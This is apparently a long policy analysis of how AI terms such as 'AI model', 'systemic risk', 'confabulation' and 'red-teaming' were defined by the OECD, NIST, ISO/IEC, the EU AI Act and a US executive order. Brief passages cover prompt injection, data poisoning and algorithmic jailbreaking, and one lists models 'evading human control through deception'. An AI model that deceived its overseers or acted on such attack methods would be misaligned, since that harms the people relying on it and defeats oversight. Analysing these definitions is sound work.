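The OECD's experts kept part of this idea in 2019. They described a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's environment, separate from the operational logic, but implied that every AI system has one. In its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD formally introduced the term "AI model" and put it in the diagram where the operational logic had been. The framework's text still described a model as a representation, but said it could also "interact" with environments. Sun and colleagues object that a model can only inform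 an action, which another part of the system must carry out. For instance, a game-playing model produces a probability for each move, and the surrounding software makes the move.

Even this wider notion did not fit systems built by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation but do not learn to predict how the world will respond. In a memorandum on its revised definition, the OECD (2024) allowed "AI model" to mean any function from inputs to outputs, so these systems also count as containing an AI model.

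Sun and colleagues count five descriptions of an AI model in the memorandum and say that these often conflict. The conflict is milder than they suggest, because the broad description of a model as a function from inputs to outputs covers the narrow ones. A function that predicts the next state of the world fits it, and so does one that chooses the next action. But the whole system also takes inputs and produces outputs, so the broad description doesn't distinguish the model from the system.

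The OECD partly adopted engineers' existing meaning of "model" rather than stipulating its own, and that meaning was itself unclear. Engineers call a large language model a "model" mainly because it descends from statistical models of language. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant, for example by making it less offensive than the text it learned from. This training makes it represent that text less accurately, but nobody thinks it is less of a model.

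### Why the boundary matters once duties depend on it

The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition. The AI Act gives one set of duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and another to providers of high-risk AI systems. A recital explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. But the Act does not define "AI model" on its own, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do not clearly define it either. A company that adapts someone else's model may therefore be unsure whether it has changed the model, and perhaps taken on a model provider's duties, or only built a system around it.

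A Chinese criminal case described by Sun and colleagues raised much the same question. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and they argued that the ability to write sexual content belonged to that model and that their app merely exposed it. The prosecutors pointed to the developers' choices, including changes to the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) and how they set the safety constraints. The court agreed that these choices had shaped what the chatbot regularly produced. The developers have appealed.

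The judges reached this result without a statutory definition of either term, and Sun and colleagues claim only that better definitions would have made the analysis clearer. The definitions would matter more if a regulator ordered a company to fix something it did not control. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because of how OpenAI had used personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI ran both the service and the model. A company that only offered a chat service on someone else's model could have changed its privacy notices but not retrained the model.

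Sun and colleagues propose defining a model, for today's neural networks, as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to use them. They would define a system as one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, a company changes the model if it attaches a small set of newly trained parameters, called an adapter, but not if it changes a system prompt or connects a database of documents.

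This distinction is usable, and the Commission could adopt it in guidelines without amending the Act. It is harder to apply to safety filters, which screen a model's inputs or outputs. Some filters are themselves trained networks. Sun and colleagues say in one place that such a filter may be part of the model and in another that filters belong to the system. They count trained parts as one model only when the parts cannot work separately, which suggests that a trained filter that can run by itself is a second model inside the same system. They also place training data "within the scope of the model", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions only parameters and architecture.

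Developers have not settled on a boundary between model and system in their own documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document covers product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues accept that companies may draw the line differently in their contracts, provided that somebody is responsible for each duty. Where no technical term fits what a legislature wants to regulate, they recommend coining a new one instead of broadening an existing one. Deutsch thinks this is the kind of stipulation that reliably works.

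### NIST's words for safety

In the 2023 framework, NIST listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST took its definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC specification. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

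Someone has to specify the conditions before anyone can apply this definition. The same chatbot might be safe for drafting emails and unsafe for advising on drug doses. The definition also concerns a system's outcomes, not its goals, so a researcher who worries that a system has hidden goals, though it has behaved well so far, needs another term.

NIST defines its terms for attacks in a separate report, AI 100-2, last revised in March 2025. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, NIST distinguishes direct prompting attacks, in which the user types the hostile instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker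 hides them in a web page or document that the system will read. Security researchers already used most of these terms and NIST mainly organized them, so it had little need to persuade researchers to adopt them.

NIST tried to replace the colloquial terms "hallucination" and "fabrication" with "confabulation", which it used for false content that a system produces and states confidently. The term appears in the framework's companion volume on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile. A footnote reports some commenters' objection that the colloquial terms attribute human characteristics to machines, which NIST counts as a risk in itself.

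The replacement, "confabulation", is not obviously less humanlike, because it comes from psychiatry, where it describes people who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. ISO/IEC had addressed the same concern more simply in 2022 by keeping humanlike words such as "knowledge" and adding a note that, in AI, knowledge does not imply understanding.

NIST's definition of confabulation also has a narrower and a wider version. In its summary list of risks, a confabulation has to be erroneous or false. In the fuller discussion, NIST also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts something the system generated earlier. If a system summarises a medical report and adds a true fact that the report does not contain, that is a confabulation only under the wider version. Two researchers who each cite NIST could therefore report different error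 rates for the same system.

Most researchers still use "hallucination", and so do the people who write international standards. In a 2025 draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC (2025) recommended a technique because it reduces "hallucinations", without mentioning NIST's term. NIST's attempt was a fair test of whether a voluntary definition can change usage, since NIST had prestige and gave a reason for the change. But nobody had to use the new word, and the old one already served its purpose.

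NIST also used "systemic risks" in a sense far from the one in EU law. In July 2024 it suggested that organisations could group the profile's twelve risks into three categories. One was "ecosystem / societal risks (or systemic risks)", which included data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. The AI Act, published the same month, ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so the profile has no terms for many of the dangers that AI safety researchers study most.

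### How a voluntary definition becomes binding

Legislators often copy existing definitions of AI. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters while compiling a handbook of AI definitions. They report in *Defining Technologies of our Time* that drafters reuse definitions whole, alter them slightly or combine them, often for laws with quite different aims and with little awareness of the assumptions they import. Almost every AI law they examined uses a variant of one of four earlier definitions, including the OECD's definition of "AI system". Congress used the OECD's wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and presidents Biden and Trump both relied on that Act's definition in executive orders. Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI leadership is a current example.

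A definition copied into law stays the same when its source is revised. Congress passed its version before the OECD dropped "human-defined" and added "content", while Colorado's legislators used the newer text in 2024. Cavello and colleagues think the wording of statutes matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. They go a little far in concluding that Congress can no longer let agencies define terms, since it can still expressly give them that power.

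A legislature can instead reward companies for following a voluntary framework. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. But companies can still use terms other than NIST's, such as "hallucinations", because the defence depends on how they manage risks.

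Buyers can also make a definition binding by writing it into a tender or contract, because a supplier must accept the terms to make the sale. The distributor of the ISO/IEC vocabulary advertises it for uses that include contractual clauses and procurement requirements. In 2023, California's governor ordered state agencies to build on NIST's framework when writing their guidelines for buying generative AI systems.

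The ISO/IEC vocabulary enters Europe through the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In June 2023 CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) as a European standard, which obliges CEN's national members to adopt the text unaltered. Japan, Australia, Brazil and India also have identical national versions, according to a retailer's list for the ISO/IEC standard. CEN's approval does not make the text a harmonised standard, which needs a request from the Commission and a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The vocabulary could still gain legal weight indirectly if a harmonised standard used its definitions.

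### The standards bodies' work since 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up under President Biden, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. The generative AI profile has entries on "information integrity", "environmental impacts" and "harmful bias", so applying the recommendation consistently would mean revising the profile too. In April 2026 NIST's website still listed the version by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024). Any change to the profile could alter the Texas defence.

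The ISO/IEC draft amendment would fill some gaps in the 2022 vocabulary. It defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system, and keeps the 2022 definition of "model" as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation, a sense the OECD has largely dropped. Read literally, the draft definition excludes a finished model that nobody has yet built into a system, although the AI Act places duties on companies that sell such models.

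The draft also describes "AI alignment" as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems match human values and expectations. "Safety alignment" is the part of that effort that puts safeguards in the system and its use. Many alignment researchers use the term "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting a system to aim at what its developers intend. Under ISO/IEC's description, a rule that stops employees from misusing a chatbot could count as alignment work. This passage appears in a discussion of societal impact, not among the formal definitions, so other committees may treat it as background.

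ISO/IEC members finished voting on the draft amendment in November 2025, and a May 2026 copy of the project record showed no later stage. A catalogue entry for the European version of the amendment gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. Work on a second amendment to the ISO/IEC vocabulary began in October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first closed.

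## 2021 to 2024: how the EU chose "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without defining a general-purpose system or model. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, both had to agree on the law, and each proposed its own term. The final text of 2024 combines "general-purpose" from the Council's term with "model" from the Parliament's, and adds "systemic risk", a phrase best known from banking.

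### From intended purpose to general purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties depend largely on what it intends a product to do. According to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Calderonio, 2023), the proposal followed the OECD's 2019 wording and defined an AI system as software that uses one of a list of techniques to generate outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". A company that sold such software for screening job applicants would have had to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

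ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a year and a half later, would also have counted as an AI system. It has an intended purpose even though people can use it for almost anything, because *Article 3* of the final Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, which may be broad. But the high-risk uses on the Commission's list were all specific, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, so the provider of an all-purpose chatbot would have had few duties. Another company that built a high-risk product on top of it would have been responsible for complying, and would have had to secure the supplier's help by contract.

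The Council tried to close this gap in December 2022 by defining a "general purpose AI system". The definition covered any system whose provider intends it "to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, video generation or translation. Providers would have had to meet requirements close to those for high-risk systems, unless they had ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith. This would have shifted some of the compliance work from the companies that build products to the suppliers that know how the underlying system works.

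The Council's definition covers ChatGPT, but it also covers a tool that only recognises speech, because many other products can use such a tool. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that the definition might even include linear regression, the textbook method of fitting a line to data. They cited a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and 13% were unsure.

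Critics of the draft offered narrower definitions. Gutierrez, Uuk and others had suggested in 2022 that a general-purpose system must be able to do some tasks "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". Two authors at Mozilla preferred a definition covering systems that have no specific intended purpose and can serve many purposes, including some the provider did not foresee.

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a definition of "general purpose AI system" much like the one from Gutierrez et al., which would have left out the speech-recognition tool. But it put its main new duties on the providers of "foundation models". Stanford researchers had introduced that term in August 2021 for a large model that developers train once on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many tasks. The Parliament's version kept the broad data and the adaptability, and added that the model must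 be "designed for generality of output". A developer might have argued that this definition didn't cover its model because it had designed the model for one job and the generality was an accident.

| Text | Term | Central wording | A speech-recognition tool | The model behind ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI system | Generates outputs for "human-defined objectives" | Covered, with duties that depend on its purpose | Covered only as part of a system |
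| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Intended for "generally applicable functions" | Covered | Covered only as part of a system |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Trained on "broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | "Significant generality", "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Probably not covered | Covered |

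The three institutions then negotiated a common text. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues summarize what each wanted. The Parliament proposed public disclosures for all foundation models, whatever their risk. The Council had wanted binding requirements a year earlier, but now preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission suggested tiers, with heavier duties for models that have "high impact capabilities".

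The negotiators agreed on tiers in December 2023. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The term "systemic risk" entered the Act as the name of the upper tier, whose providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents.

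If the Parliament's term, "foundation model", had survived, lawyers and researchers would have shared it with nearly the same meaning. "General-purpose AI model" had no such following among researchers. That made it easier to define, because it displaced no existing meaning, but researchers who were happy with "foundation model" had no reason to switch.

### Four ways to test for generality

Every text after 2021 depended on distinguishing general systems from narrow ones, but none explained how to do it. Uuk and his co-authors treated this as a question about "distinct tasks". They examined four candidate tests, looking for one that was practical, worked for many kinds of AI and would not go out of date quickly.

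One is quantity, the number of tasks a system can perform. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, had suggested that the EU draw up an official list of tasks and set a minimum, perhaps ten. Whether a system met the minimum would depend on how finely the list divided up work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 tasks and another of about 300 broader activities. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. Someone would also have to update the official list as new products made new tasks possible.

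Performance means how well a system does the tasks. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the report would be terrible. Regulators could measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, but they would have to choose among a great many and decide what score is good enough.

A test of adaptability would measure how easily a system takes on new tasks, ideally from a few examples or none. The developers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, customised OpenAI's language model GPT-3 solely for the game. With the right prompts, players could still get the model to do other tasks, which nobody could do with a face-recognition system.

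Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers make a model larger. A model with 100 billion parameters may do a task that a similar model with 1 billion cannot, and by late 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 such cases in language models. Uuk and colleagues think observing such abilities is generally a good sign that a system is general-purpose, but they do not think emergence is an ideal test. People cannot always predict which systems will develop new abilities, and failing to observe any proves little.

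They recommend counting a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four tests, but they also say the tests work best together. These recommendations conflict because, if passing any one test is enough, the loosest threshold determines which systems count. A low threshold for the number of tasks would then admit all the weak programs that the performance test should keep out. They propose no thresholds and warn that developers might fail a test on purpose to escape regulation.

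The final Act partly reflects three of these tests. "A wide range of distinct tasks" concerns quantity, "competently" concerns performance, and one of the criteria in Annex XIII is whether a model can take on new tasks without more training. It is hard to say whether Uuk and his co-authors influenced the wording, since the Parliament's text already referred to "distinctive tasks". The legislators didn't say how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform to count as competent.

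### The definitions in Article 3

Point 63 of Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into a variety of systems. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns from the structure of the data itself, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. The words "including where" make this only an example, so a model that learned in some other way could also qualify. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model for download or through an online service.

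Lenhart and colleagues object to the word "competently" in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. They say it seems to imply that only competent models are dangerous enough to regulate, although incompetence is often the reason for regulating people. Their objection to the definition is fair, but the Act has other rules for poor tools in sensitive uses. A recruitment system built on a poor model, for example, must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

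Point 63 excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model that, on a literal reading of this exclusion, is not yet a general-purpose AI model. *Art. 52 AI Act*, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition, gives a provider two weeks to notify once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or once it becomes known that the model will. According to a recital reproduced by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, early notice matters especially for the compute threshold because of how training works.

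Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this definition recursive. "Relative" is probably a better word, since the definition works like "as tall as the tallest building". We can find the tallest building without first defining "tall", but only because we know how to measure height. Point 64 does not specify which capabilities count, who records them or how many models are among the most advanced. Its definition of "high-impact" also does not refer to impact.

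The standard is relative, and the European Commission accepts in a set of questions and answers that the models in the upper tier may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to it. A model could therefore have high-impact capabilities when it is released and no longer have them two years later, without having changed.

Point 65 defines "systemic risk", and a risk has to meet several conditions to qualify:

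- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build on it to their customers.

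The most disputed condition is "specific to". Lenhart and colleagues note that older and simpler algorithms have discriminated against people for decades. If a new model does the same, that risk is not, on a strict reading, specific to its high-impact capabilities. But *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law but cannot treat them as binding rules, so the recital does not settle the dispute.

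Point 66 defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes. Few duties apply specifically to such systems unless somebody puts them to a high-risk use, in which case intended purpose matters again. Lenhart and colleagues relay the example of a teacher who decides to grade pupils with a chatbot. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the teacher or the school may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to complete the paperwork required of providers.

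Point 67 defines a floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic on the kind of numbers computers use for decimals. The Act's threshold applies to the total number of these operations used in training, but both Carey and Lenhart et al. describe it as a number of operations *per second*, which would measure a computer's speed. A cluster performing 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach a total of 10^25. If specialists in AI law can misreport one of the Act's clearest definitions, much agreement on "significant generality" seems unlikely.

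### From a compute threshold to a "systemic risk"

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, turns these definitions into a classification. For most companies it works as follows:

1. The model is general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model.
2. Its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
3. Because it has high-impact capabilities, it is a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk".

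None of these steps requires anyone to identify a risk, and the definition of systemic risk in point 65 plays no part in the ordinary route to the label. *Recital 111*, from the same European Commission edition, connects capabilities to risk by asserting that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It describes training compute more cautiously, as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act came into force.

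The definition of systemic risk does matter if a provider contests its model's classification. A provider whose model is over the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, even though the limits of that category are disputed. The definition also matters once a model is in the upper tier, because the provider must then assess and reduce its systemic risks.

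Compute is a sensible starting point because developers know roughly how much they have used, whereas many of a model's abilities are discovered only after its release. But it is a rough guide. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, with 3.8 billion parameters, beat much bigger ones on a common test of knowledge, apparently because of better data and design. Lenhart and colleagues add that a threshold gives developers a reason to train just below it without making their models any safer.

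Partly for this reason, the Act provides other routes into the upper tier. A model below 10^25 FLOP still belongs there if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
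- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's autonomy, its ability to take on new tasks, and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, for which the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Carey complains that the annex does not specify how to weigh these criteria against one another, or whether the list is complete. A designated provider can later give reasons and ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

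A model designated for its reach could be labelled "with systemic risk" without posing any systemic risk as the Act defines the term. Suppose the Commission designates an unexceptional model because thousands of European businesses depend on it. Under point 65, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model may not have. A court would probably find a way to avoid this result, since Recital 111 treats reach as a sufficient ground by itself. The Commission's research centre has published an external study on this, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

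The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through delegated acts. Article 51 says that it "shall" do so, but only when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A fixed threshold is likely to become outdated as models grow. In 2019 engineers considered Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters, a very large language model, and four years later Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion. Carey predicted that the Commission would use the power often, but the figure in Article 51 was still 10^25 when the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union.

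Carey overstates two claims: that the threshold offers no certainty, and that it rests on the false assumption that models below it pose no systemic risk. A company that has trained a model with a tenth of the threshold compute knows that the presumption does not apply to that model, and the power to designate exists because smaller models may be dangerous. Carey is more convincing in saying that the threshold gives no information about what the risks are. The Act leaves much of the task of specifying them to the Code of Practice, which model developers helped to draft alongside academics and civil society groups.

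As with the four-fifths rule, someone could use the number 10^25 but leave out the right to rebut, the power to designate and the criteria in the annex. They would then be treating the number as a cut-off for "systemic risk", whereas the Act treats it as a starting point.

### What "systemic risk" kept from finance

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that an entire system will break down, rather than just one of its parts. Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay other banks. Some of those banks then fail too, and the rest sell assets to raise cash. Prices fall, which hurts even banks that never dealt with the first one. Economists look for evidence of this danger in correlations, where many institutions get into difficulty together. The 2008 crisis is the usual example.

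The AI Act keeps the idea that harm can spread far from its source. It also keeps the concern for the wider economy, since EU financial law already described systemic risk partly by its consequences for the internal market. But it drops the requirement that a system of linked institutions fail. Harm can spread "across the value chain", from one model into many products, even if those products are unconnected.

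Two cases show how the Act's meaning of systemic risk differs from the one used in finance. If a highly capable model helped someone develop a biological weapon, that would be a leading example under the Act, whose Recital 110 mentions such weapons. A bank regulator would see a catastrophe but no systemic failure. Now suppose that hundreds of firms rely on the same mediocre model for trading decisions, and an error in it makes them all sell at once. This is a textbook systemic risk in finance, but it might not count under the Act, because the danger comes from everybody using the same model and would be just as great if the model were less capable.

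Recital 110 comes closest to the older meaning when it mentions an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, but this is one item in a long list that also includes disinformation, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

Carey describes the change as a move from risks that arise inside a system to risks that also arise from a technology's contact with society, such as damage to democratic processes. Financial regulators can study well-documented crises, but less can be known about most of the harms in the recital because they have not yet happened on the scale the Act addresses. This difference doesn't show that the drafters misused the word "systemic", which other officials had already stretched. The OECD used "systemic risks" in a 2003 report for threats to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications, and the EU's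 Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to deal with "systemic risks" but doesn't define the term.

Using a familiar label still has drawbacks. An economist who reads that a model poses a "systemic risk" will ask which system might collapse, and the Act does not specify one. If a dispute reached the Court of Justice, a lawyer could use the financial sense to argue for a narrow reading of point 65, much as ordinary meaning helped Carol Anne Bond.

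### What the Act leaves undefined

Article 3 contains 68 definitions, but several of the Act's key terms are not among them. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". It also doesn't define "significant generality", "competently", "most advanced", "reach" or "value chain". It has no general definition of "high-risk" and instead lists categories of high-risk systems, such as safety components of certain products or tools for particular sensitive uses.

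Some of these gaps are harmless. A list is often clearer than a definition, and no legislature could define every word. The Commission can fill other gaps by issuing guidelines, which are easier than a statute to revise as models change.

The Act's failure to define "alignment" is a different kind of omission, because the word is central for many AI safety researchers. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but neither the recital nor Article 3 explains the phrase. The phrase is close to the narrower research sense, in which an aligned system aims at what people intend. It doesn't settle whose intent matters when a user asks for malicious code that the developer never wanted the model to write, or whether a model that behaves well without sharing anybody's aims would be aligned. A provider can use "alignment" in any sense current among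 researchers, and regulators have no definition in the Act with which to correct it.

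## 2023 to 2026: US federal definitions that lost their legal force

The AI Act is still in force, so nobody can yet tell how much of its vocabulary would stay in use without it. The United States offers a rough test. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that defined "dual-use foundation model" and "AI red-teaming". His successor revoked it less than fifteen months later, so anyone who kept using the order's terms after that did so for reasons other than its legal force.

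### What the order defined

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, joined "dual-use", a word from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses, to the Stanford researchers' term "foundation model". An AI model belonged to the new category if it met four conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
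- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

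This definition is closer to what many AI safety researchers worry about than the EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models. But nobody can apply it until a model's abilities are known, and the government wanted reports on models that companies were still planning. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it set them, the department had to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

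The reporting thresholds did not quite match the definition. A specialised model of protein sequences could be trained with more than 10^23 operations without having tens of billions of parameters or being useful in a wide range of contexts. Its developer would have had to report it even though, on a strict reading, it was not a dual-use foundation model. A dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold could meet the definition without its developer having to report it.

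The order does not explain the choice of 10^26, which is ten times the EU's figure. The round power of ten looks more like a judgement about where to start than the result of a calculation. Public estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold probably lay above every model then on the market. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed. This does not show that the two thresholds were chosen to match, because many other pairs of numbers would fit together just as well.

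### Who had to do what

Executive orders direct federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA policy database, classes this one as applying mainly to the government. The order applied to companies indirectly, by directing the Commerce Department to use its powers under the Defense Production Act to require reports. A company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or had shown that it intended to, would have to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected those parameters, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump took office.

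The order did not require a company to red-team its model, but until NIST issued guidance, the company had to report any red-team testing it did on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication. The meaning of "red-teaming" therefore affected what a company had to disclose.

The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The rest of the definition describes usual practice, as a dictionary entry might, without setting further conditions. The testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" perform it. The first part alone could cover an ordinary benchmark run to look for flaws.

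### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 items, along with orders on subjects such as Covid vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank. The complaints in the preamble are about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and there is no mention of AI.

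Trump repealed the definitions for reasons other than their quality, which makes the revocation a cleaner test than it might have been. He also told two senior advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Documents NIST wrote because of Biden's order therefore did not lapse automatically.

### "AI red-teaming" while the order stood

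A definition can stay in use after losing its legal force only if people had already adopted it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, 104 research papers and the comments NIST received when it asked the public how to carry out its tasks under the order.

The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. They covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Some companies hired experts, and two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, so they tended to choose harms that were easy to produce. In other cases one language model attacked another. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but only half led to public examples of it, and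 none led the developer to withhold the model.

The papers varied as much. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people judge differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Some researchers typed hostile prompts by hand, some used an algorithm to alter a prompt until it got past the model's safeguards, and some tampered with the training data. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on the scope of red-teaming, how to organise it or how to judge its success. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

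This evidence about the order is weaker than it first appears. The reviewers searched for "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety may come from work that its authors would not have called red-teaming. All six exercises took place before Biden signed the order, so they are not evidence that companies ignored its definition.

The comments to NIST are better evidence, because people wrote them in response to the order. Many companies and civil society groups told NIST the definition was vague, and several supplied their own. Google complained that people often use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for all sorts of safety testing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguished red-teaming prompts, which look like normal language, from the prompts used in other adversarial attacks. OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to distinguish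 testing a model from testing a whole system. OpenAI said it red-teams ChatGPT again when it changes the interface, even if the underlying model stays the same. The order had blurred this distinction by defining red-teaming as a search for flaws in an AI *system* and then asking for results from red-teaming a *model*.

Some of these disagreements were as much about power over testing as about the meaning of "red-teaming". Google wanted outside testers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla called for independent red-teaming and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted testers who represented the expected users. If NIST had required outside testers in its definition, companies could not have claimed to have red-teamed a system without letting outsiders test it.

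Some of the companies most likely to have to report under the order were asking the government what its central testing term covered. The definition therefore failed one of the conditions for having taken hold, which is that the parties it binds agree with one another and with the regulator about its scope.

### "AI red-teaming" after the revocation

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order's definition in full. Its title page is dated 21 November 2024, before the order was revoked, and it describes NIST's work under the order as current. The paper appeared on a preprint server in March 2025, two months after the revocation, but the text had not been updated, so the quotation is not evidence that the definition remained in use.

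Ahmad and colleagues cite the definition only as background. They classify red-teaming in their own way, by whether people, software or both generate the attacks and whether the testers come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI had been using outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, so it did not get the practice from the order.

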